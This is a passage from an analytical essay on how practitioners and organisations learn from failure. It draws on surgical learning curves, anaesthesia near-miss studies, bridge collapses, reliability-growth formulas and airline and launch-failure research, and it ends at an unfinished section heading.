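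Something like this may have happened in November 2026, when technology failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. It also describes organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI has found, and sometimes causing new glitches. Banks and the NSA blamed rushed patches of this kind for some of the outages, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

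The government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The patching explanation is consistent with this, since separate organisations can make similar mistakes under similar pressure. But organisations have a reason to favour that explanation, because hurrying to protect customers sounds better than neglecting old equipment. Several large outages can also happen in the same month by chance.

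*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the same warning from former security officials, that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime if people are careless. This general danger is easier to accept than the explanation for any one outage.

Better information sharing would solve only part of the problem. In early November, associations of infrastructure companies cited the danger from AI in asking Congress for a ten-year renewal of a law on sharing information about cyber threats (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). With shared information, a company can learn sooner which flaws attackers are using and patch those first, but it does not gain more staff or a safe time to shut down a payment system.

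AI could eventually speed up repair as well, by writing patches and testing them on copies of an organisation's systems. The effect would be hard to measure with existing data. Shi and colleagues could tell when most patches came out but not when people installed them, because only the users have those dates. Public records can therefore show patches for a program coming out sooner and sooner while many of the computers running it remain unprotected.

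## How much experience do practitioners need before their judgement can be trusted?

Steamboat engineers were right to distrust the Evans safety guard, but many of them were wrong about why boilers exploded. They based both judgements on the same years of work, which probably gave them better evidence about the guard than about explosions. An engineer could watch a guard perform badly trip after trip, but he might work for a decade without seeing a boiler burst, and he might not survive if he was in the engine room when one did.

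Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The work must be regular enough that early signs reliably predict later events, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. They had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who usually thought of one good plan and carried it out without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

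A burning building meets the first condition, because there are probably signs before it collapses. The price of a single share does not, because it already reflects any useful public information. Some uncertainty is acceptable, since a good poker player loses many hands but still learns which bets are favourable.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because his unwashed hands spread the disease.

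When either condition is missing, confidence is no guide to whether a judgement is sound, because people cannot tell whether a hunch comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. They tend to feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if it is limited and poor. Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their job but not others. An auditor, for example, may be very good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. Professionals who become confident at a task where they get plenty of feedback can carry that confidence over to one where they get almost none.

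The two conditions are hard to check. Philip Tetlock followed political experts' long-term forecasts for about fifteen years before it was clear that the experts did no better than newspaper readers. With a new technology, it may be too early to know whether there are reliable warning signs to learn.

### Thirty operations, or two hundred?

Around 1990 surgeons rapidly took up a keyhole method of removing gallbladders, using a camera and long instruments passed through small cuts. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main duct carrying bile from the liver, and leave the main duct intact. Cutting the main duct by mistake can cause serious infection and liver damage, and patients often need further surgery.

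Most of these surgeons already knew the open operation well, but with the new method they could no longer feel the tissue with their hands, and they saw it on a flat screen. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* (2026) reports that most of them learned the method on courses of one to three days and then operated without structured supervision.

*The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995) analysed records of 8,839 keyhole gallbladder removals by 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons. Thirteen of the surgeons caused 15 bile duct injuries. The surgeon's experience with the operation was the only factor that significantly predicted an injury. In the study's statistical model, the risk of injury was 1.7% in a surgeon's first such operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth.

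The club's earlier study, *A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (1991), found a similar drop, although it counted each surgical group's patients together. *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, Gibbs and Auerbach's review for a US health agency, also describes a Belgian survey.

| Study | Early injury rate | Later injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Surgeons Club, 1991 | 2.2% in each group's first 13 patients | 0.1% |
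| Moore and Bennett | 1.7% at a surgeon's first operation (estimate) | 0.17% at the fiftieth (estimate) |
| Belgian survey | 1.3% in a surgeon's first 50 operations | 0.35% |

Moore and Bennett also report that 90% of the injuries came within a surgeon's first 30 operations. This cannot be an exact count, since 90% of the 15 injuries is 13.5, and Gibbs and Auerbach treat it as a prediction of the model. If it is roughly right, and every surgeon did at least 30 operations, the injury rate was about 0.8% across the surgeons' first 30 operations (1,650 in total) and about 0.02% across the remaining 7,200. The later rate is far below the 0.17% estimated for the fiftieth operation. The data show that beginners were more dangerous, but 15 injuries are too few to determine how the risk fell with experience.

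There is also no agreed number of operations that makes a surgeon proficient. Reitano, de'Angelis and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy has not been defined*, found nine studies, but only five gave a figure, ranging from 13 to 200 operations. Some studies looked mainly at injuries, while others also looked at operating time or switches to open surgery. A surgeon may learn to avoid injuring patients long before becoming fast. The reviewers rated all nine studies as low or very low in quality.

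A surgeon's own record is little help in deciding when to trust them. A surgeon with a true injury rate of 1%, several times the later rates in the table, would still have about a 60% chance of performing 50 operations without an injury.

### Why surgeons did not notice

Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, studied 252 injuries using operating notes, X-rays and 22 videotapes. They attributed 97% of the injuries to a visual illusion and 3% to poor technical skill. In the most common type, tissue held the gallbladder against the main bile duct and hid the cystic duct, so the surgeon mistook the main duct for the cystic duct, carefully cleaned it and deliberately cut it.

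In 75% of the cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury. Routine X-rays taken during surgery showed the injury in 43 cases, but surgeons read only nine of them correctly. X-rays were useful mainly when surgeons already suspected an injury. Surgeons who took one for that reason found the injury in 17 cases out of 18.

By Kahneman and Klein's standard, surgeons got poor feedback on the injuries they caused during keyhole gallbladder surgery. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), a survey covering 77,604 operations, found that half of the injuries were discovered only after surgery. By then the patient might be in another hospital, and the surgeon would have to recall one operation among many that had seemed normal.

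The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Way and colleagues counted an error as misperception whenever a surgeon deliberately cut one duct believing it was another. That definition almost guarantees that illusion will be the explanation. They also studied only operations that went wrong, so they cannot say how often other surgeons met the same illusion and saw through it. If experience reduces injuries, as the club's records suggest, surgeons may partly be learning to see through the illusion. But Gibbs and Auerbach note that surgeons who have done more than 100 operations still cut the wrong duct, so experience does not eliminate the error.

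### A surgeon's learning and the profession's

The surgeons in the 1995 study averaged about 160 operations each between 1989 and 1993, or roughly 40 a year. At that pace a surgeon would pass the riskiest stage in about a year, but the profession as a whole took much longer. Injury rates rose from below 0.2% in open surgery to between 0.5% and 1.5% when keyhole surgery arrived. *Beyond the learning curve* (Halbert, Pagkratis et al., 2016) found a rate of 0.08% in New York State in 2005–2010, about the same as the historical rate for open surgery.

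A profession that keeps letting beginners operate alone can have a high injury rate for years, even if every member improves. One change was that trainees began to learn the operation under supervision. By about 2000, American surgeons had typically done more than 50 of these operations by the end of their training.

Not everyone accepts that the rate fell. *Cholec80-CVS* (2023), a paper on using AI to check surgeons' view of the ducts, says it has been constant for 30 years. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) puts major injuries at 0.15% to 0.36% in recent large studies, two to four times the New York figure. Halbert and colleagues counted only patients who had surgery on the bile duct within a year, which misses injuries that doctors treated in other ways. The early 1990s look worse than later years, but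 it is unclear whether keyhole surgery ever became as safe for the bile duct as open surgery had been.

New equipment can also restart the learning process. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) used US insurance records from 2010 to 2019 to follow surgeons who began removing gallbladders with robotic instruments. It estimates that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. About 87% of the surgeons did fewer than ten. So few did hundreds that the estimate must be rough, but most patients clearly had a surgeon who was still early in the learning curve. Some surgeons had chosen gallbladder removal because it was a familiar operation on which to practise with the robot.

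### Anaesthesia and the study of near misses

Doctors have used anaesthesia since 1846. For most of that time they could learn little about fatal mistakes from their own practice because deaths from anaesthesia were too rare. If one anaesthetic in 10,000 kills a patient, an anaesthetist who gives 1,000 a year will see one death a decade on average.

For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues interviewed 47 anaesthetists at one American teaching hospital about mistakes that usually did no lasting harm. They collected 359 preventable incidents, an average of nearly eight per person. Human error played a part in 82% of them, and outright equipment failure accounted for 14%. The most frequent problem was a breathing tube coming loose from the machine. Staff also changed the gas flow by accident and picked up the wrong syringe.

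Badly designed equipment, inexperience and unfamiliar machines contributed to many of the human errors. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *From the Literature*, at least a third of the incidents studied by Cooper's group involved mental errors by people who were paying proper attention. A follow-up paper, *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984), raised the number of interviews to 139 and incidents to more than 1,000. The interviews gave the profession a list of things to fix that no anaesthetist could have compiled alone, although they could not show how often mistakes happen and missed the ones that nobody noticed or remembered.

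Other institutions followed quickly. Doctors, manufacturers and insurers set up the safety foundation in 1985. Around the same time, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying malpractice claims that insurers had closed. About a third involved breathing problems, which usually ended in death or brain damage. Claims files are detailed, but they cover only patients who sued. In 1986 Harvard's teaching hospitals published monitoring standards that required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing tube came loose.

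Experts disagree about how many lives all this saved. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine said that deaths had fallen from about two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse replied in 2002 that the true rate was nearer one in 13,000. Much of the gap arises because some studies include any death to which anaesthesia contributed, while others include only healthy patients whom anaesthesia alone killed.

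John Eichhorn, who helped write Harvard's standards, reviewed about a million anaesthetics given to fairly healthy patients at its hospitals from 1976 to mid-1988. Anaesthesia alone had killed five patients, or one in 200,000. All five died before the hospitals adopted the standards in 1985. By that strict count, anaesthesia at Harvard was already about as safe as the Institute later said it had become.

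Eichhorn found ten serious accidents in 757,000 anaesthetics before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. If the risk had not changed, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable about one time in five. Hospitals were also buying devices that measure blood oxygen, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement to the written standards. A Danish trial of about 20,000 patients, published in 1993, found that these devices revealed many more episodes of low oxygen but did not clearly reduce deaths or complications, though the trial was far too small to detect a change in such rare deaths. Anaesthesia very probably became safer, and the standards addressed a hazard that Cooper's interviews had identified, but nobody has measured the standards' separate effect well.

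### Judgement that wears out

Experience can also become less reliable with time. In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major bridge failures had occurred roughly 30 years apart. The American engineer Henry Petroski later developed the idea.

| Year | Bridge | Type | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girders with iron ties | |
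| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | 30 |

They argue that the engineers who develop a new form know its weak points and allow for them, while their successors inherit a form that works and make it longer or lighter until a factor that hardly mattered in the early bridges causes a collapse. At Quebec, the designers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge gave its 2,800-foot span a very narrow, shallow deck, and a moderate wind twisted it apart four months after the bridge opened. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so engineers had once known about the danger.

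Five dates are not much evidence for a cycle. The gaps are strikingly even, but bridges fail often enough that someone looking for a disaster near each thirtieth year can usually find one. The table leaves out the 1850 collapse of the Angers suspension bridge in France, which killed more than 200 soldiers, and the 1967 collapse of the Silver Bridge in the United States, which killed 46 people, more than the Milford Haven and West Gate collapses combined.

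The pattern implied another failure around 2000. London's Millennium footbridge swayed alarmingly when it opened in June of that year, and its owners closed it within days, but it did not fall and nobody died. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007 and killed 13 people, investigators blamed undersized steel plates in its 1960s design, which has little to do with extending a familiar type of bridge beyond earlier limits. The 30-year interval probably results from which failures were selected. The explanation behind it is more believable, because the Quebec and Tacoma Narrows collapses support it even without a regular cycle, and because companies also lose production skills they once had.

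Success is part of the problem. A designer whose last ten bridges stood up has an encouraging record, but it doesn't show how close any of the bridges came to failing.

### What shortens the process

Some of the best evidence is for supervised training. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study in which eight surgeons did ten keyhole gallbladder operations under supervision, while eight others had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, the supervised group reported major complications in 0.5% of operations and the other group in 2%. The groups were small and the surgeons reported their own results, but the gap was widest in their first ten operations, as one would expect if supervision helped. In *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, an early assessment of the operation, 35 of 40 panel members said surgeons should practise on animals and then operate on patients under expert supervision,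 but many surgeons skipped the supervised operations.

Simulators let people make mistakes without hurting anyone, but they can teach only the failures that their designers know about. In a 2002 trial led by Neal Seymour at Yale, 16 trainee surgeons, some of whom had practised on a computer simulator, cut away part of the tissue attaching a real gallbladder to the liver under supervision. The trainees who had not used the simulator made about six times as many errors. The trial did not test whether trainees could tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct, and the worst injuries start with confusing the two.

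Collecting cases helps practitioners recognise failures that each of them seldom meets. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care for newborns who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did, but could not at first say how. Researchers asked the nurses to go through particular cases in detail and drew a list of signs from their accounts. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults. The researchers confirmed the list at a second hospital and used it to train new nurses, so they no longer had to discover every sign themselves.

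Way and colleagues are less hopeful about training alone. They report that in other dangerous jobs, extra training has had disappointing and short-lived effects on errors that come from how people perceive and reason. They would rather change the system, for example by taking X-rays more often or finding a simpler way to show where the ducts run.

Practitioners can accumulate experience when their equipment stays the same. Gibbs and Auerbach found that skill at one keyhole operation did not carry over to another. Surgeons who had mastered keyhole gallbladder removal still needed 25 to 30 operations to become proficient at keyhole surgery for acid reflux. People who evaluate AI systems face a harder version of this problem because developers replace the models within months.

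Where experience cannot produce good judgement, a formula sometimes does better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with statistical predictions. The formulas did better in about half of the studies and the experts in only eight, while the rest showed no difference. Formulas do better in such settings mainly because they apply weak clues consistently. But building one requires many similar cases with known outcomes, and conditions that won't soon change, and these are often missing in the early years of a technology.

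## What sets the pace: years, amount of use, or number of failures?

A dangerous surgeon can perform 50 operations without injuring anyone, and a technology can likewise be used many times before it fails in a particular way. How soon anyone can discover that failure depends on the number of uses, so years matter only because use accumulates over time.

### How much use reveals a failure?

Suppose a failure occurs with probability p each time people use a technology. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, e^(−pn) must fall to 0.05, so pn must be about 3 and n about 3/p.

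It takes about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand uses, and about 30 million to have the same chance of seeing one that happens once in ten million. At their 2025 rate of about 21 million flights a year, the newest generation of airliners would reach 30 million flights in 17 months. Concorde, which made about 1,850 flights a year, would have taken some 16,000 years.

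People also have to recognise a failure when it occurs. If they recognise each one with probability d, the number of uses needed rises to 3/(pd).

| How often the failure occurs | Uses needed if people recognise every occurrence | If they recognise 1 in 10 | If they recognise 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Once in 10 million uses | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

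Poor detection can cancel out the advantage of heavy use. Suppose people use one machine a million times a year and recognise 90% of its failures, and use another 50 million times a year but recognise only 1%. This is equivalent to 900,000 fully observed uses a year for the first machine and 500,000 for the second. If both have the same hidden fault, people will probably find it sooner in the first machine, even though they use it less.

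Heavier use also brings the discovery sooner without reducing the number of people harmed before it. If d is the chance that somebody recognises any one occurrence of a failure, the failure will occur 1/d times on average by the time it is recognised, however rare it is. If people recognise one occurrence in 100, they will miss about 99 first, and only better detection can lower that number. The chance that a doctor would recognise a case was high for thalidomide's limb defects and very low for Vioxx's heart attacks.

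The formula is optimistic, because one recognised case seldom proves a cause. A 95% chance of three recognised cases takes about 6.3/(pd) uses, roughly twice as many as for one. The formula also assumes that the failure is equally likely in every use. Thalidomide could cause birth defects only when taken during a period of about two weeks in pregnancy, so millions of doses taken by other people revealed nothing about this risk. The linked cracks in the Aloha aircraft needed years of corrosion as well as thousands of flights, so even a large fleet of new aircraft could not have revealed that kind of failure.

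### Reliability growth

Most products have many failure modes, some much more common than others. The common ones tend to appear first. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, explains that testing has diminishing returns because each remaining failure takes longer to find and remove.

In 1964 J. T. Duane, who worked at General Electric, found a regular pattern in this process. He looked at equipment whose makers were fixing faults as they found them, and plotted the average time between failures against the hours of testing. When both axes had logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line, and NIST reports that many engineers have since seen the same thing. A straight line on such a plot means that the failure rate falls as a power of accumulated use:

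M(t)/t = a × t^(−β)

Here M(t) is the total number of failures in the first t hours, so M(t)/t is the average failure rate so far. The constant a sets the starting level, and β, the growth slope, sets how fast the rate falls. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the usual range for β during tests meant to improve a product. The current failure rate equals the average multiplied by 1 − β. It is lower than the average because the average includes the early period, when failures were more frequent.

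With a = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives these figures:

| Hours of use | Failures so far | Average failures per 1,000 hours | Current failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a slope of 0.5, each hundredfold increase in use cuts the failure rate to a tenth. With a slope of 0.6, the same cut takes about 46 times as much use, and with a slope of 0.3, it takes more than 2,000 times as much. ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* notes that no theory predicts the slope, so engineers have to estimate it from past failures.

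The pattern holds only while people keep finding and fixing the causes of failure, the fixes cause few new problems, and the product is used in much the same way. If nobody fixes anything, β is zero and a million hours of use bring no improvement. Estimates can also be too pessimistic because, according to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), they generally ignore improvements that engineers make after the last test.

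The formula also explains why progress can slow from year to year even when engineers work just as hard. If people use a product for the same number of hours each year, accumulated use grows tenfold between the first year and the tenth, but the next tenfold increase takes until year 100. If accumulated use doubles every year, each tenfold increase takes 3.3 years.

When use grows this steadily, its effect is hard to tell from the effect of time. If accumulated use rises by a constant percentage each year, a power law in use makes the failure rate fall by a constant percentage each year. Steamboat explosions per person-mile fell tenfold while traffic grew fortyfold, which would fit a power law with a slope of about 0.6 or a fall of 8% a year equally well.

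### What a redesign does to old evidence

After 30 million uses without a particular failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that it happens less than once in ten million uses. If the maker then redesigns the product and only a tenth of the old experience still applies, the engineer has the equivalent of 3 million uses and can rule out, with the same confidence, only failures more common than one in a million.

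Experience with the older parts of a system provides no evidence about how often a completely new part will fail. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the new part could still fail once in a thousand uses, however good the record of the parts around it. Earlier 737 models gave the 737 MAX a long record, but almost none of it was evidence about MCAS.

Frequent redesigns put a ceiling on how much evidence can build up. If a product gets n uses a year, and each yearly redesign leaves a share r of the earlier evidence relevant, the total after many years is

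n(1 + r + r² + …) = n/(1 − r)

If half of the evidence survives each redesign, the maker never has more than two years' worth, even after a century of sales. If 90% survives, the limit is ten years' worth. Growing use raises the limit, but much of the latest version's use may then be too recent for slow failures, such as corrosion, to have appeared. Nobody knows exactly what share of the evidence survives, so engineers have to judge how far a change affects the rest of a product. De Havilland's experience with jet fighters shows how easily they can overestimate what carries over.

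### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

Very low failure rates are difficult to prove even if the design never changes. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argues that the most critical software is often required to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. They wrote it in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours, according to their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

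By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that a program fails no more than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers. If the program fails during the test and programmers fix it, they must repeat at least some of the testing because the program has changed.

A shorter test supports a much weaker claim. Suppose engineers start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. If the program then runs for t hours without failing, its chance of lasting another x hours is t/(t + x). A program that has run for 10,000 hours has a 99.9% chance of lasting another ten, an even chance of lasting another 10,000, and about one chance in 100,000 of lasting another billion. The program may be reliable enough to last a billion hours, but 10,000 hours of testing can't establish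 that.

Engineers can do better if they have other good evidence. Airliner makers use the record of similar jets, but developers of a new kind of program have no such record. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can replace some testing, though the specification may omit something that happens in real use.

### Do airlines learn more from varied accidents?

We can use these formulas to estimate how soon a failure could be discovered, but not whether an organisation will act on it. British Airways recommended a change to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but investigators of Air France's Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France had not made it. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) uses this example to explain why it compares airlines with one another. The airlines all had the same regulator and similar access to accident reports, but some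 improved more than others.

Haunschild and Sullivan collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Two people read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance. The researchers then measured how varied each airline's causes were with an index:

H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose accidents all had the same kind of cause scores 0, and one with four equally common kinds of cause scores 1.39. The researchers calculated this score over the previous three years, giving recent events more weight, and tested whether it predicted the number of events per 100,000 departures. They controlled for the airline's size, age and profits, the number and severity of its past events, and the miles the whole industry had flown.

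Airlines whose events had more varied causes had fewer events afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety across events predicted 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, which is large compared with the average of 4.07. Pilot errors also became less common. Repeated events with the same kind of cause did not generally make that cause rarer, except when each event had only one cause.

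Haunschild and Sullivan think varied accidents make it harder to blame one person and move on. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace engine covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for a common cause and found that its staff were under pressure to leave on time.

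The effects of the variety of accidents and their number are hard to separate in this study, because an airline that has more accidents usually has more kinds of accident (the correlation was 0.82). When the researchers added variety across events to their model, the number of past events no longer had a statistically significant effect. This favours variety, but the two measures are so closely related that a modest change in the data might favour number instead.

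Chance may also explain some of the improvement, since an airline that has just had an unusually bad few years will probably have better ones next, even if it learns nothing. Haunschild and Sullivan reply that chance should have reduced repeated causes of every kind, but they found a reduction only for single-cause events. That is a reasonable defence of their result on repeated causes, but it doesn't directly test their result on variety.

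### Do rocket builders learn more from failure than success?

Success and failure are easier to tell apart in space launches, since a rocket usually either reaches orbit or doesn't. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared what launch organisations learned from each. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later.

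Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly this knowledge faded. A year later, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates continued, after five years they would have about 56% of the knowledge from a failure and less than 1% of the knowledge from a success.

The study's statistical method may have produced much of this result. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's paper among several that predict each outcome from the organisation's running totals of successes and failures. It tests this approach on sequences of 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure. These sequences involved no learning, but the method produced a statistically significant effect in most of them. Past failures appeared to make later failures less likely, and past successes appeared to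 make them more likely.

This happens because the success total rises between failures while the failure total stays the same. Each such stretch, except perhaps the last, ends with a failure, so the failure always comes when the success total is at its highest for that stretch. In the model, success therefore appears to make failure more likely, and each past failure then has to appear to lower the risk again.

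The researchers also tried both the usual method and a safer one on records of American liver transplants. The usual method, which uses running totals, covered about 41,700 transplants at hospitals that began doing them in 1989 or later. These hospitals seemed to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the effect was only about half as strong as the one the method produced in random data. The safer method covered about 111,600 transplants and tested whether a death changed the risk for the next patients at the same hospital. Right after a death, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the usual risk of around 1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

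This is good evidence against immediate learning, but the test could have missed slower learning. It covered a hospital's ten previous transplants, which span only about three months at the average interval of about nine days. A hospital might take longer than that to review a death and change its procedures.

The criticism weakens the rocket study more than the airline study. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study used a three-year window, which stops the totals from growing indefinitely and resembles the critics' recommended solution. The other variables in Madsen and Desai's rocket study may have reduced the problem, but its finding that organizations learn more from failure than from success is close to what the method produces from random numbers.

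The launch industry's overall record adds to the doubt. Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* that more than 5% of launches fail, with no significant improvement in fifty years. Individual organisations could still have learned a great deal. New rockets fail more often than established ones, so a steady supply of new designs could have kept the overall failure rate high even as older designs improved.

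### How a safety effort fades

Organisations can also forget what they learned. NASA enlarged its safety staff and raised their status after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler used the two accidents to develop a theory in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). They argue that a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from goals such as innovation, but that this effect weakens until the organisation is prone to another serious error.

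UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a test of the theory on 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error, meaning a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or the FDA's refusal to approve a drug. Afterwards, the companies tested drugs more, published more articles about new trials and applied for fewer patents. These changes faded with time. The researchers blame staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and the complacency that follows a quiet period.

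Some of this could have happened without any change in companies' attitudes. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company may have to run more trials, and if a drug leaves the market, the company has less money for research. But Polidoro reports in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016) that companies also paid more attention to the safety of their other products. The FDA's demands about one drug explain that less easily.

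A greater weakness is that trials, articles and patents measure a company's priorities, while the theory is about its errors. A company may run fewer trials because it has answered the urgent questions. Eight years is also a short time to see a company learn, forget and fail again.

NASA's accidents suggest that organisations lose the habit of taking warnings seriously more easily than they forget technical lessons. Challenger broke up because of a faulty seal, and Columbia because a piece of foam damaged its wing. NASA still knew how to make the seal, but it had become less willing to let a warning delay a launch. Engineers can build a lesson about a seal into the hardware, where it will outlast the people who learned it, but an organisation has to maintain the habit of heeding warnings through each change of staff and budget.

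Success can make that habit harder to keep. In Liu and Triantis's simulation (*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*), organisations that cared more about safety had fewer errors and so gained less knowledge from failure. The model contains no new data, and its result follows from the assumption that failures are the source of such knowledge. But any organisation that learns only from its own accidents will have fewer to learn from as it becomes safer.

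### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The effects of use and time are easy to separate when two similar technologies have very different amounts of use, as with Concorde and the Boeing 737, but much harder to separate within one industry. Alaska Airlines' accident rate fell from 95.5 per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.3 in 1981–86, and American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 to 3.8. But over the same years the industry also flew more, switched to jets and got new rules. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with many types of aircraft became safer as the whole industry's mileage grew, but they acknowledge that mileage is also a proxy for better technology and regulation.

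*Severity* is harder to assess. The drug study covered only serious errors, so it cannot show whether smaller ones would have led to less learning. Madsen and Desai found that organisations learn little from near misses and small failures, according to strategy+business, but the problem with running totals may affect this result too. In the airline study, severe past events predicted fewer later events at airlines with few types of aircraft and more at airlines with many types.

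The space shuttle offers an unusually close comparison between a mild failure and a severe one. In 2002 Atlantis lost a piece of foam during launch and came home safely, and NASA made only a minimal investigation. After the same kind of event destroyed Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned about the danger from Atlantis, so the severity of the Columbia disaster seems to have mattered mainly because it gave NASA a stronger incentive to investigate.

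*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) divides the conditions for learning into the three named in its title, which helps in comparing the older cases. American steamboats and factories had the same research on boilers, but steamboats got effective rules 62 years sooner, which suggests a difference in motivation. The makers of thalidomide and Vioxx both had reasons to doubt bad news, but the birth defects from thalidomide were much easier to trace to a drug than the harm from Vioxx, which suggests a difference in the ability to find causes. These comparisons separate motivation from ability better than the statistical studies do, although each pair also differed in other ways.

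Small airlines had few chances to learn from their own experience. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, the 174 smallest airlines had about two recorded events each in 15 years, while the 12 largest had about 44 each. The small airlines therefore had the most to gain from other airlines' experience. But airlines that flew few types of aircraft, which were mostly small airlines, showed no sign of improving as the industry's experience grew. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that the larger, more complex airlines had better access to information about the rest of the industry and were more likely to have departments to study it.

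## Does incident reporting make learning faster?

A company can learn from another company's mistake only if it hears about it, preferably before the same mistake kills someone. Near-miss reports help because near misses are usually more common than accidents. Suppose a fault causes an accident once in a million flights and a near miss ten times as often, and pilots report one near miss in five. Reports of the fault then arrive twice as often as accidents, so a report has a two-in-three chance of coming first. Reports also cut the average wait for the first sign of the fault by two-thirds.

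This assumes that one report is enough to get a fault fixed, but a fix takes six steps. Someone has to notice that something went wrong, report it and work out the cause. Then the people who face the same danger have to hear about it, someone has to change the equipment or the instructions, and someone has to check that the change worked. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 26% of near misses lead to a working fix. If five steps succeed 95% of the time and one only 10%, fewer than 8% do, and collecting more reports will do little good unless reporting is the weak step.

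### A valve that stuck twice

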